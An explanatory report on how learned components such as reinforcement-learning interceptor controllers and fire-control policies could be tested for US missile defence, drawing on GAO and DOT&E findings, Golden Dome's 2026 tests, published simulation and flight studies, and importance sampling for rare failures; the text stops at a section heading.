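The US Missile Defense Agency has often failed to carry out the flight tests it planned. *Missile Defense* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the agency completed two of seven planned flight tests in fiscal 2019 and about a third of them each year over the decade. GAO warned that without these tests the agency could not fully evaluate its weapons or conduct simulations.

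The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Assessing Missile Defense Flight Test Plans* (2023) attributes about two-thirds of the flight test cancellations, delays and changes between 2017 and 2022 to causes inside the Missile Defense Agency. Half of these came from deliberate decisions, such as new test objectives, and half from problems such as late development. When a flight test does not go ahead, the agency may use another method that gives less confidence. The institute recommended that the agency formally track how much confidence it loses each time. For a discrimination model, this record would show which of its supposed abilities had never been checked against a real object in flight.

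### Threats that change faster than the models

Since fiscal 2021, DOT&E has warned that adversaries develop missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops flight targets and simulated threats. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the chapter on ranges and equipment in the same annual report, describes a similar problem for weapons in general. For example, only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies were available for operational testing of recent electronic warfare programmes for ships. The Missile Defense Agency first flew a hypersonic target in a flight mission in fiscal 2025, although Russia and China already have hypersonic gliders in service, according to Guetlein's Senate testimony.

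Outdated threat data also affects conventional software, but with a learned model the problem may go unnoticed. Developers normally train a model on some of their examples and test it on the rest. If all the examples come from the same simulator, the test examples contain the same outdated decoys as the training examples. Suppose every simulated decoy spins faster than the warhead, because the last decoy that intelligence agencies observed did so. The model may learn to rely on spin and score 99% on the test examples, then fail against a new decoy that spins slowly.

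DOT&E recommends "parametric" threats, whose features testers can vary quickly and methodically instead of building one fixed design at a time. This should help learned models more than most software. Developers could train a model on decoys with a wide range of sizes, spin rates and temperatures, so that it relies less on any one feature. Testers could then find the model's limits by varying the same features until it fails. They would still need some threat models that the developers had never seen, preferably written by a separate team, because developers can tune a learned model to a range of decoys as well as to a single one.

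### Patriot and the debris of earlier intercepts

The agency has increased the rate at which independent reviewers accredit its simulations, but DOT&E still finds "significant gaps". It reports that the agency has no accredited model of Patriot for its system-wide tests and has not validated its models of the debris left by an intercept.

The Patriot gap matters most for fire control. A program that divides incoming missiles among Patriot, THAAD and Aegis needs an accurate hit rate for each. If the simulated Patriot hits 90% of the time and the real one 70%, any planner will assign it too many targets. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might also develop tactics that depend on the error, such as holding back other interceptors and relying on Patriot to hit whatever gets through. Correcting the hit rate later would mean retraining the policy. DOT&E cannot use combat results to determine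 the real hit rate because it has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance.

An intercept breaks the target and the kill vehicle into many pieces, which spread out along the path of any missiles that follow. The next interceptor's sensors have to find a warhead among these pieces, and the defenders have to decide whether the first shot worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each shot destroys a warhead 80% of the time and that the defenders fire a second time only if they see that the first shot failed. With perfect damage assessment, the warhead survives 4% of the time. If a learned model mistakes a surviving warhead for a destroyed one 30% of the time, the warhead survives 8.8% of the time. A developer who trained the model on unrealistic debris could not know whether its true error rate was 30% or 3%.

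DOT&E wants the agency to fly intercept tests against realistic targets before it runs the scored simulations, so that it can match the debris models to real data. The order also matters for learned components, because if developers train a model on simulated debris and a flight later shows that real fragments look different, they will have to correct the simulation, retrain the model and repeat its tests.

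### Narrow scenarios and a cancelled simulation

DOT&E says the flight tests and simulations have covered too little variety in countermeasures, electronic attack (such as jamming), debris, the number of missiles in a raid, and engagements in which several defence systems work together. Computing power is part of the difficulty, because the agency has sometimes struggled to keep its ground tests running in real time as models of threats and weapons have grown more complex. A rehearsal before the current series of ground tests revealed many integration problems early.

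Raid size is a particular concern for a learned fire-control policy. A policy trained only on raids of ten or fewer missiles might handle fifty well, or it might keep using a tactic that only works when interceptors are plentiful. Jamming raises a similar problem for discrimination, because it can change the radar measurements the model relies on. Testers could discover how the models respond only by including large raids and heavy jamming in validated simulations.

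The agency had been building the End-to-End Digital Integrated System-Level Simulation, a tool that could have run such cases from launch to impact. It was to model the whole defence digitally and in detail, to complement the real-time ground tests. The agency withdrew funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E states that without such a tool the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed". It had already warned of the problem a year earlier, when *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* (Sherman, 2025) reported its concern about two planned weapons, the Next Generation Interceptor and the Glide Phase Interceptor.

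A system with several learned components needs end-to-end simulation more than a conventional system does. When developers update a discrimination model, its probabilities may change slightly, and a fire-control policy trained on the old probabilities may then choose different shots. Each model could pass its own tests even though the combination performs worse. An end-to-end simulation would let engineers run the system with the old and new models through the same thousand attacks and compare the outcomes. Developers could also use it to train a fire-control policy. Without it, they would have to use a simpler simulation or link several separate ones, each with its own gaps in accreditation.

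Testing of the Next Generation Interceptor will depend heavily on simulation because the interceptor will fly so few times before it enters service. Collins plans one experimental flight in 2028, the first two flights of the complete interceptor in 2029, and delivery in 2030. He says the interceptor can use several kill vehicles to "autonomously engage and defeat multiple lethal objects". GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found that the agency was testing the interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it. If its target selection included a learned model, a handful of flights could expose a gross error but would be too few to measure the model's error rate.

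### A rejected test plan

The agency sets out its tests in an Integrated Master Test Plan, which it updates twice a year and DOT&E reviews. In December 2024 DOT&E disapproved version 26.1 because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. A large part of the problem was two ageing ships, the Pacific Tracker and Pacific Collector, which carry the instruments that record missile tests over the ocean. All the agency's flight programmes depend on these ships.

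Congress then provided $530 million in fiscal 2025. The money pays for a ship to replace the Pacific Collector, part of that ship's radar, and part of a second ship. DOT&E says the funding resolves "one of the major reasons" for its disapproval. The agency still has to budget for the rest, and it expects the ships to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031. Golden Dome's first capability is due in the summer of 2028, so the old ships will have to record the tests before then.

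Guam's planned defences combine new and existing weapons that must together protect the island from ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles. DOT&E reports significant gaps in the data on how these weapons work together, and too few test resources to close them. The Army's plan to automate work done by its air defence crews draws on the Guam system, so developers may be writing or training software for weapons whose combined behaviour is poorly understood.

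### One capability at a time

DOT&E has objected since fiscal 2022 that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability instead of recreating realistic combat. The agency regards step-by-step testing as a strength, and says that each test builds on earlier ones, adds harder objectives and comes closer to real operations. It uses ground tests for the many threats and environments that it could not afford to reproduce in flight. SpaceNews reported that Syring, a former director of the agency, described the approach as "build a little, test a little, learn a lot". He scheduled flights without an intercept before flights with one.

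Failures are easier to diagnose when a test introduces few new elements. If a test fails and only the radar is new, engineers know to check the radar first. With six new elements, they may have six possible causes to investigate and a destroyed interceptor. In March 2025 an Aegis crew tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target and simulated firing at it, to reduce the risk in a later live intercept. If the live shot misses, engineers will know that the tracking has worked before.

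The method is good at showing that something can work, for example that a radar in Alaska can pass usable data to a command centre. It is much worse at showing how often something goes wrong, which is the main question about a discrimination model. DOT&E wants realistic intercepts because they would supply data to validate the simulations, show how different defence systems affect one another, and cover operations that combine land, sea, air and space. A learned model needs such tests for all three reasons, since its developers can't list in advance every combination of conditions that might confuse it.

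The agency is now moving to a new plan, which Collins calls the High Frequency Test Strategy. Besides the quarterly test opportunities, the plan will combine flight, ground and cyber tests that the agency used to run separately, and include military operators, who can develop their tactics during the tests. Tests will follow a fixed schedule, and the agency will add new software or hardware when it is ready.

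A fixed test schedule suits software that changes often. Over the past year, the agency sent 15 rapid updates to Aegis ships after their software had been certified. DOT&E says that the updates THAAD has received in response to real-world events should undergo appropriate operational testing. Updates to a learned model would need particular care because retraining can change its answers on objects unrelated to the update, whereas an engineer who edits one rule can usually tell which other functions it affects. Before each release, developers would need to repeat the old simulated tests, run the new ones, and use the quarterly flights to check cases where the old and new versions of the model disagree.

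More frequent testing will also need more money and people. The Institute for Defense Analyses found that the agency's testing ambitions had already grown without a matching increase in funding or staff, while its ranges and software tools aged. DOT&E asked the agency to secure resources for the faster schedule and planned to review the changes during fiscal 2026. In its chapter on resources, DOT&E also identifies a need specific to AI for test staff who know enough about software and data analysis to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems".

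### Golden Dome's live-fire events of 2026

Golden Dome's tests are much larger than the Missile Defense Agency's usual demonstrations. In August 2026 General Guetlein revealed that the programme had held two tests, which his deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, later described as live-fire exercises. TWZ's *Golden Dome Missile Defense Shield At Risk Of Grinding To A Halt* (2026) reports that Guetlein challenged the agency in January to stage a major test by the summer, and that it did so in under six months at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. He said the test put more threats in the air than any other in the range's history and met every objective he had set.

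Guetlein said both tests showed that the command system, sensors and weapons would be effective against threats "as they are currently designed". That qualification matters because DOT&E has warned about how quickly threats change. He also called the White Sands test "a fraction" of what the programme must do by 2028, and promised a more complex test in 2027.

Gibson told a security conference in late August that the tests focused on software and new links between sensors and weapons, but that officials also wanted to put the test ranges under stress. According to DefenseScoop, he said the programme had invited companies to watch, including some without an established Pentagon programme. He said "We want to learn where failure is", but officials have not described any failure in either test.

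Few other details are public. Guetlein did not identify the equipment and said, "We can't talk about those tests," according to Aerospace America's *Guetlein* (2026). Reports disagree on where the tests took place. DefenseScoop's *Guetlein* (2026) places both at White Sands, while other reports place only one there. SIGNAL Media's *Golden Dome for America Invites Industry Partnerships* (2026) quotes Gibson as saying the office was discussing the exercises only "after the fact, and that's intentional".

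Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth may have described one of them in June. He announced a "first milestone test" for Golden Dome in which a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" drones and cruise missiles, The Debrief (2026) reported. *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* (Keller, 2026) reported that he had watched a demonstration at White Sands on 23 June, with lasers of 20 to 300 kilowatts and several microwave weapons. The place and month match the test that Guetlein described, but officials have not said that they were the same event.

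If the targets were drones and cruise missiles, the test covered a different problem from long-range missile defence, because these weapons stay in the atmosphere, where balloon decoys do not work. White Sands is also far too short for a target of intercontinental range. Hegseth's use of the word "autonomously" does not establish that any component used machine learning. Guetlein has said that his office uses AI to interpret sensor data in a digital system called ApexR, but not whether ApexR was used in either test.

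An outside reviewer judging a learned component from these events would need to know how many targets flew, how many shots the defence fired and how many missed, what decoys or jamming it faced, and which decisions the software made alone. The reviewer would also need to know whether the developers knew the scenario beforehand, since they could have tuned the software to it. Officials have published none of this. In November 2026 the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests, but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) noted that specifics were still hard to obtain.

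## Experiments with learned interceptors and fire control

Few details of Golden Dome's trials are public, so the open evidence on learned components comes mainly from universities and small companies. Most of their experiments are done entirely in simulation. A few teams have flown learned policies on real aircraft, but no published experiment has used one to steer a missile into another missile.

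### Three flight controllers in one simulator

*Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) compares three flight controllers on a small simulated interceptor that has to hit a dodging hypersonic target. The interceptor and target start 20 to 25 km apart, high in the atmosphere, and close at 5 to 7 km per second, so an engagement lasts about four seconds. A miss of less than 25 cm counts as a hit. All three versions use proportional navigation to compute the acceleration the interceptor needs, and differ only in the controller that moves the fins to produce it.

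The conventional controller multiplies its measured errors by set numbers, called gains, to decide how far to move the fins. Engineers choose the gains for a few combinations of speed and altitude, and the computer interpolates between them. In an intermediate design, a learned policy adjusts the gains during the flight. In the fully learned controller, the policy turns sensor readings directly into fin movements, without gains. Gaudet trained both policies by reinforcement learning, varying the aerodynamics and the target's manoeuvres between practice flights.

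Each case in the table covers 5,000 simulated engagements, so chance alone would shift a percentage by less than 1.5 points either way.

| Condition | Conventional | Learned gains | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance, target does not manoeuvre | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Manoeuvring target, nose-cone distortion 0.5 milliradians | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Same, distortion 1 milliradian | 60% | 70% | 90% |
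| Same, distortion 2 milliradians | 35% | 45% | 69% |
| Same, distortion 5 milliradians | 11% | 15% | 27% |
| Distortion 0.5 milliradians, target turns twice as hard | 52% | 53% | 83% |

The distortion comes from the radome, the nose cone that covers the seeker. It bends incoming signals slightly, by an amount that depends on where they pass through it. When the interceptor turns, the bend changes, and a target flying straight appears to move. The guidance system responds to this false movement with another turn, which changes the bend again. One milliradian, the angle spanned by one metre seen from a kilometre away, is enough to spoil a collision that must be accurate to 25 cm.

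Under mild disturbance, the learned controller hit 95% of the time and the conventional one 70%. Gaudet converts this into an "interceptor ratio", the number of conventional interceptors needed to match one with the learned controller:

IR = ln m₁ ÷ ln m₂,

where m₁ is the learned controller's chance of missing and m₂ the conventional controller's. Here that is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.30, or about 2.5. The formula follows from setting m₂^n, the chance that n conventional interceptors all miss, equal to m₁, so it assumes that misses are independent, although several interceptors facing the same manoeuvre may well miss together.

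The ratio can also be high when both controllers perform poorly. At the worst distortion it is 2.7, slightly higher than under mild disturbance, but the learned controller hits only 27% of the time. By the same formula, a defender who wanted a 95% chance of stopping one target would then need ten learned interceptors or 26 conventional ones.

Gaudet also trained a version of the learned controller with a feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier readings. In ideal conditions, where the other designs never missed, it hit in 6% of flights and exceeded the airframe's load limit in 34%. The successful version has a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, so it can detect a persistent error and keep increasing the correction, as the conventional controller does by design. Good results for one learned controller are poor evidence about another, even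 one trained for the same task in the same simulator.

The comparison between controllers is slightly uneven. Gaudet helped the two designs built on the conventional autopilot by giving them perfect roll control. But the fully learned controller had extra rounds of training with aerodynamic errors of up to 40%, whereas Gaudet tuned the conventional controller with errors of at most 10%. When the test included errors of 40%, the fully learned controller had a hit rate of 84%, compared with 60% for the conventional controller.

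### Unfamiliar manoeuvres in a familiar simulator

The average hit rates hide large differences between manoeuvres. Against a target that makes a single sustained turn, the conventional controller hit 98% of the time and the learned one 99%. Against a weaving target, the rates were 47% and 95%. The rates also depended on how fast the target weaved. At one weave per second, the conventional controller's hit rate fell to 24% and the learned one's to 88%. At one weave every half second, the conventional controller's rate rose back to 50%, but the learned one's dropped to 63%, though weaves this fast were within its training range.

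An attacker who knew which controller the defender had could choose a weave to exploit its weaknesses. Gaudet drew manoeuvres at random and did not train an opponent to find the hardest one for each controller, so the true worst-case performance could be even lower.

Gaudet tested whether the policies could cope with new situations by changing the starting conditions. The target came in from 30 to 60 degrees above the interceptor instead of 0 to 10, and the ranges of speed and distance were wider. The learned controller hit 92% of the time, the learned-gains design 83% and the conventional controller 73%. Gaudet then added two manoeuvres that had not appeared in training. Against the "vertical S", in which the target's acceleration flips from one extreme to the other at regular intervals, the learned controller hit 70% of the time and the conventional one 42%. Against a weave whose rhythm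 keeps changing, the learned controller hit 92% of the time, the conventional one 58% and the learned-gains design 54%.

These results are encouraging, because a policy that had merely memorised its training manoeuvres would probably have done much worse. However, they cover only some kinds of distribution shift. The targets and starting positions were new, but the simulator still used the same equations for the nose cone, sensor noise and airflow. A real nose cone heated unevenly at hypersonic speed might bend signals in a pattern that the simulator's formula cannot produce at any setting. Gaudet's random aerodynamic errors guard against some differences between the simulator and reality, but only the kinds that the simulator includes.

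Gaudet tuned the conventional controller in the same simulator, so errors in the simulator could inflate the hit rates of both designs. The difference between the two rates is therefore more reliable than either rate alone, though a learned policy can fit a simulator's peculiarities more closely than a controller with only a few gains. Gaudet accepts that any controller of this kind would need extensive simulation before a flight test, and suggests that the learned-gains design would be easier to certify.

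### Estimating how the target moves

In all these runs, the simulator gave the guidance system the target's exact velocity relative to the interceptor. A real interceptor has to estimate that velocity from its seeker's noisy measurements of direction and distance. Gaudet left estimation to a companion study because the estimate has a large effect on performance in this scenario.

*Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro, 2026) kept the fully learned flight controller and compared ways of estimating the target's motion. The standard tool is a Kalman filter, which predicts the target's next position, compares the prediction with the new measurement and corrects its estimate. A plain filter assumes that the target's acceleration stays roughly constant. A more elaborate method runs seven filters at once, each with a different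 assumption about how the acceleration is changing, and combines their estimates. In the learned version, a policy predicts the change in acceleration (the "jerk") and feeds it to a single filter.

| Target's manoeuvre | True velocity | Learned estimator | Seven filters | Plain filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of weaves and abrupt jinks (in training) | 91% | 62% | 47% | 40% |
| Changing weave (new) | not reported | 58% | 31% | 23% |
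| Vertical S (new) | not reported | 46% | 31% | 26% |
| Single sustained turn (new) | not reported | 72% | 72% | 83% |

Performance fell by 29 points when the best available estimate replaced the true velocity. That drop is larger than the learned flight controller's 25-point advantage over the conventional one under mild disturbance, although the starting conditions of the two studies differ somewhat. Gaudet and colleagues did not test the conventional controller with estimated velocities, so it is unknown how much of its 25-point disadvantage would remain. A controller that reacts quickly could gain more from accurate information or lose more from inaccurate information.

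The last row of the table shows a weakness in the learned estimator. Of the three manoeuvres that were not in its training, it beat the plain filter on two but lost by 11 points on the simplest, a single turn. It hit less often on that turn even though its typical error in estimating the target's acceleration was 34 metres per second squared, against 84 for the plain filter. Its training had rewarded accurate estimates of the target's motion, but not hits. Developers who tested the estimator on its own would have concluded that it was better against this target, although the complete interceptor performed worse with it.

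Gaudet and colleagues suggest that adding the single turn to the training set would probably help, but might reduce performance against harder manoeuvres. The developer would then have to decide how often to expect each manoeuvre, and an opponent can change those frequencies after the interceptor enters service.

### Learned agents in real fighters

The best-known transfer of learned policies from simulation to aircraft was in fighter combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a simulated dogfighting contest in which a learned agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The simulator gave the agents their opponent's exact position. Heron's agent relied on head-on gun attacks, which US pilots are not allowed to practise because of the risk of collision.

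The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can run experimental control software while a safety pilot stands ready to take over. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, at times within 600 metres of it. DARPA did not publish who won. It announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take control during the dogfights, and that the team had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

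These flights showed that a policy trained in simulation can fly a real fighter aggressively without breaking the safety rules, but they are weaker evidence about interceptors. The X-62A carried no radar, so the agents did not have to find the opponent with their own sensors, the step at which the simulated interceptor lost most of its accuracy. The team could also land, study the data, correct the software and fly again, whereas an interceptor's developers lose the vehicle on every live test and may get only a few tests before it enters service.

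Later projects have moved towards combat at longer range. DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is developing agents for air combat beyond visual range, where sensor information is less certain. In May and June 2025, an agent from the German company Helsing controlled a Swedish Gripen E fighter in three flights with a safety pilot aboard, the last against a real Gripen D. Saab, which makes the aircraft, called the flights a success but gave no win rates.

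### A learned interceptor drone in flight

van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, came closer to real interception. They trained a policy to fly a small propeller aircraft, with a wingspan of about 1.7 metres, into the path of another drone. A camera in the nose and detection software find the target, a Kalman filter estimates its position and speed, and the policy sets the throttle and control surfaces about 50 times a second. Passing within 3 metres counts as an interception, because the weapon would carry an explosive. That is 12 times the miss that Gaudet allows, at less than a hundredth of the closing speed.

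The team trained the policy in stages of increasing difficulty, with faster targets, more wind, longer gaps in detection and larger random errors in the simulated aircraft. They compared it with two hand-written controllers, one that used proportional navigation and one that pointed the aircraft at the target. They ran 48,384 simulated engagements across nine stages, each with a realistic and an ideal camera, and another 14,256 that varied one condition at a time.

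With the realistic camera, the learned policy did best overall. It intercepted 78% of the most strongly manoeuvring targets, compared with 62% for the pointing controller and 54% for proportional navigation. But it did worse than the pointing controller, intercepting 70% compared with 92%, when the target flew in a straight line at 20 metres a second, faster than most targets in its training. Its success rate also fell from 83% when it approached from behind, as it mostly had in training, to 47% when the target crossed at 45 degrees.

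Early flight tests against a moving aircraft went badly. The target was hard to keep in the camera's view, and when an attempt failed, the team could not tell whether the policy or the detection software was at fault. They therefore switched to virtual targets. Software drew a box on the camera image where a target would have appeared, and the pursuing aircraft flew at it. This let them test the control without relying on the detection software or risking a collision. Once the policy could intercept virtual targets, they returned to a real one.

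| Target in real flight | Successes | 95% interval (Wilson) | How the team judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 5 of 6 | 44–97% | Video of the aircraft passing through the drawn target |
| Virtual, moving at 8 metres a second | 4 of 8 | 22–78% | Recorded positions within 3 metres |
| Real aircraft, with evasive inputs from its pilot | 3 of 6 | 19–81% | Close approach before the pilots took over |

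The intervals are so wide that the flights neither confirm nor contradict the simulator. If the policy's true success rate against the moving virtual target were 78%, four or fewer successes in eight attempts would happen about 8% of the time. The flight and simulation measures also differ. In the flights against a real aircraft, the pilots took over to prevent a crash, and the target's flight log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch, so the team reconstructed the distances from video and the interceptor's own estimates. In stills from the three successful approaches, the target was about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres away. The aircraft probably came closer afterwards, but the evidence does not establish that all three approaches would have met the 3-metre standard used in simulation.

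Most of the failures began with the policy's inputs. In two flights against the moving virtual target, the interceptor turned away, probably because the filter had produced a range estimate far outside anything in training. In the first of the six engagements with a real aircraft, the detection software locked on to something else, perhaps a bird, and the policy steered the interceptor towards it. The simulator had included missed detections but not false detections.

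The simulator and the aircraft also differed in more mundane ways. The policy was trained on data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but on early flights it arrived only 10 to 20 times a second. An earlier design also took the time since the engagement began as an input. This value stayed small in the simulator, but in flight the program ran continuously while a pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the value grew beyond the training range and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. More runs in the same simulator would not have exposed either problem, because it did not reproduce the conditions that caused them.

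The simulator's equations of motion also contained an error, which the team found only after the flights. It had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. Van Hamersveld and colleagues take the policy's success despite this as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable, since the policy coped with physics quite different from what it had trained on. But the error happened to make training harder than flying. If it had made turning too easy, the policy might have learned manoeuvres that the real aircraft could not perform. Missile developers would have fewer chances to discover such a mistake, and the Pentagon's test office already reports gaps in the accreditation of the simulations they would depend on.

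The team trained more than 120 policies, with varying success in simulation, and reports the one that succeeded in flight. The results show that such a policy can work, but not how often a newly trained one would. The hand-written controllers never flew, so their disadvantage was shown only in simulation. The learned policy swings the rudder from side to side throughout a flight, most strongly when the estimated distance to the target is large. The team tested several explanations, including better range estimates and air braking, but the tests supported none of them.

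The target in the last trials flew at roughly 15 metres a second, and the interceptor's top speed was about 40. The team describes the threat as Shahed-type attack drones, which can exceed 69 metres a second. A useful interceptor would therefore need a faster airframe, a new simulation of that airframe and a retrained policy.

### Learned fire control

Fire control has had no comparable public flight tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) trained a policy to choose targets for four fixed weapons defending three zones of different value against 50 attacking drones. The weapons take time to turn and half a second to recharge, so they cannot stop every drone. Ten times a second, the policy receives noisy positions and uncertain classifications of the drones and picks a target for each weapon. Its reward is a penalty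 for each drone that gets through, equal to the drone's explosive power times the value of the zone it hits.

Over 500 simulated attacks, the learned policy let through an average of 40.7% of the possible damage, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule. The policy also kept its weapons aimed at a target 67% of the time, against 53% for the rule. The average damage does not show how often the most valuable zone was seriously damaged.

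How impressive the improvement is depends on the rule, which scores each drone by its explosive power and its distance from the zones, weighted by the zones' size and value. A drone's score is the same for every weapon and ignores how far each weapon would have to turn to aim at it. The learned policy receives the aiming angles as input, which may explain part of its advantage. Palmas says real systems commonly use a rule that picks targets to minimise expected loss, but tested the policy only against the simpler rule and random choice.

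Recent exact methods provide a much stronger benchmark for the basic assignment problem. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) report in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* that matching 200 weapons to 200 targets directly takes at least tens of minutes, while recent exact methods can handle more than 10,000 of each. These methods use "patterns", each a set of weapons that could engage one target. The program starts with a small collection of patterns, finds the best plan it can make from them, and then searches for a new pattern that would improve the plan, without having to list every possibility. When no such pattern exists and the program has resolved any fractional assignments, the plan is optimal.

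Pytlak and colleagues extend the method to attacks in which new targets appear at random. The program, which has no learned parts, plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again with the latest information. Such a solver would be useful for testing a learned policy even where it is too slow for combat. Evaluators could run both on the same recorded attacks, find the cases where the policy's plan is much worse than the optimum, and look for what those attacks have in common.

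The solver's plan, though, depends on the value assigned to each target and the estimated chance that each weapon will hit it. Those hit rates are uncertain because of the missing data on Patriot and the untested decoys. The best plan also depends on the commander's aim. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), which studies defenders who shoot, check the result and shoot again, prescribes one rule for clearing an attack as fast as possible or destroying every threat by a deadline, and a different rule for getting the most out of a limited stock of interceptors. With a learned policy, the designer chooses the aim when writing the reward. Palmas's reward includes no penalty for firing, so it gives the policy no incentive to save interceptors for a second wave.

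Learned methods may be more useful where the problem does not fit the solver's equations. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model to assign interceptors as an attack develops. It points out that conventional methods usually choose the targets first and then work out the flight paths. This keeps the calculation manageable but can miss a better combined plan. Using a language model makes testing harder, however, because small changes in how the software describes the situation to the model could change the assignment.

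Palmas presents the drone-defence policy as a tool for advising a human operator, who would approve or change its choices. The 500 simulated attacks involved no operators, so they did not test that arrangement. The simulated drones followed preset flight paths and did not react to the defence. Palmas's list of future work includes decoys, coordinated attackers and a live trial.

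## Automated search for rare failures in simulation

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attacks would probably not have appeared in the 500 attacks that Palmas simulated, or even in the 5,000 engagements that Gaudet used to calculate each hit rate. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving vehicles have the same problem and have developed ways to steer a simulator towards failures instead of waiting for them.

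*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. An engineer may need only one example to repair a model, but an official deciding whether to field it needs the failure rate. To find the most likely failure or estimate the rate, testers need a disturbance model, which gives the probability of everything they vary, such as sensor noise, wind or another aircraft's turns.

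### Why plain Monte Carlo is wasteful

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, testers draw conditions at random from the disturbance model, run the simulator and count the failures. If the true failure rate is μ, then N runs produce about N × μ failures, and the random scatter in that count is about its square root. The relative error is therefore about

1 ÷ √(N × μ).

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, or about 100 million simulation runs if the rate is one in a million. Three million runs without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is below one in a million, but estimating a rate of one in a million with 10% error takes more than 30 times as many.

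*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 plain runs of a commercial self-driving truck's software took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds a run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one computer about 150 years. Spread over many rented computers at the paper's quoted price of $1.20 an hour, they would cost about $1.6 million. A weapons programme could afford that once, but it would have to pay again for each type of attack and each time the model was retrained. A detailed missile simulation is also probably slower than the truck's.

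### Importance sampling

Testers can save most of those runs by making difficult conditions common in the simulator and then correcting for having done so. This is importance sampling, and the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1 ÷ N) × Σ w(x) × F(x), with w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x).

Here x stands for the conditions in one run, and F(x) is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not. The disturbance model gives those conditions probability p(x), and the testers drew them with probability q(x). The weight w(x) reduces the contribution of any failure that the testers made artificially common.

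Suppose, in an invented example, that bright debris blinds an interceptor's seeker in one engagement in 10,000, and that the interceptor misses 10% of the time when blinded and never misses otherwise. The true failure rate is one in 100,000, so a thousand runs of plain Monte Carlo would almost certainly contain no failures. If the testers blind the seeker in half of the runs instead, they should see about 50 misses in a thousand. Each miss is weighted by 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, and 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. The relative error is about 14%, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 5 million runs to match it.

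The method can go badly wrong if the testers overlook another cause of failure. Suppose an arrangement of decoys also occurs once in 10,000 engagements and always causes a miss, which makes the true failure rate 11 in 100,000. The testers draw the other half of their runs at random, so a thousand runs have only about a 5% chance of including that arrangement. Usually they would report a rate of one in 100,000, which is 11 times too low, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If the arrangement did turn up once, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about one in 500, which is 18 times too high. If they had excluded the arrangement, no number of runs would correct the estimate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes the same instability when failures fall into several separate groups.

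An engagement also lasts many time steps, each with its own disturbances, so testers can rarely design q by hand. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to do it. The network takes the current state of the simulation as input and proposes the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, the algorithm retrains the network to produce disturbances more like those in the runs that came closest to a likely failure. The weight of a run is the product of p ÷ q over all its time steps.

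They tested the method on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repeats. They compared it with plain Monte Carlo and the cross-entropy method, an older form of importance sampling that, in this test, ignored the current state.

| System | True failures per 100,000 runs | Average error, plain Monte Carlo | Average error, cross-entropy | Average error, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
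| Pendulum kept upright | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Self-driving car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction, so its estimate of the failure rate was about half the true value. All ten repeats gave nearly the same low estimate, so a tester who relied on agreement between runs would have trusted a wrong answer. Delecki and colleagues could detect the error because their simulators were fast enough for 10 million plain runs of each system. A missile developer with a slow simulator could not make that comparison.

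Some newer work attaches a formal guarantee to the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds that hold, with a stated confidence, for a finite number of runs. DNV, the assurance company behind the paper, explains in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the procedure is to find the likely failure region, concentrate the tests there, and then certify the failure probability. The guarantee accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes in the disturbance model.

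### Adaptive stress testing

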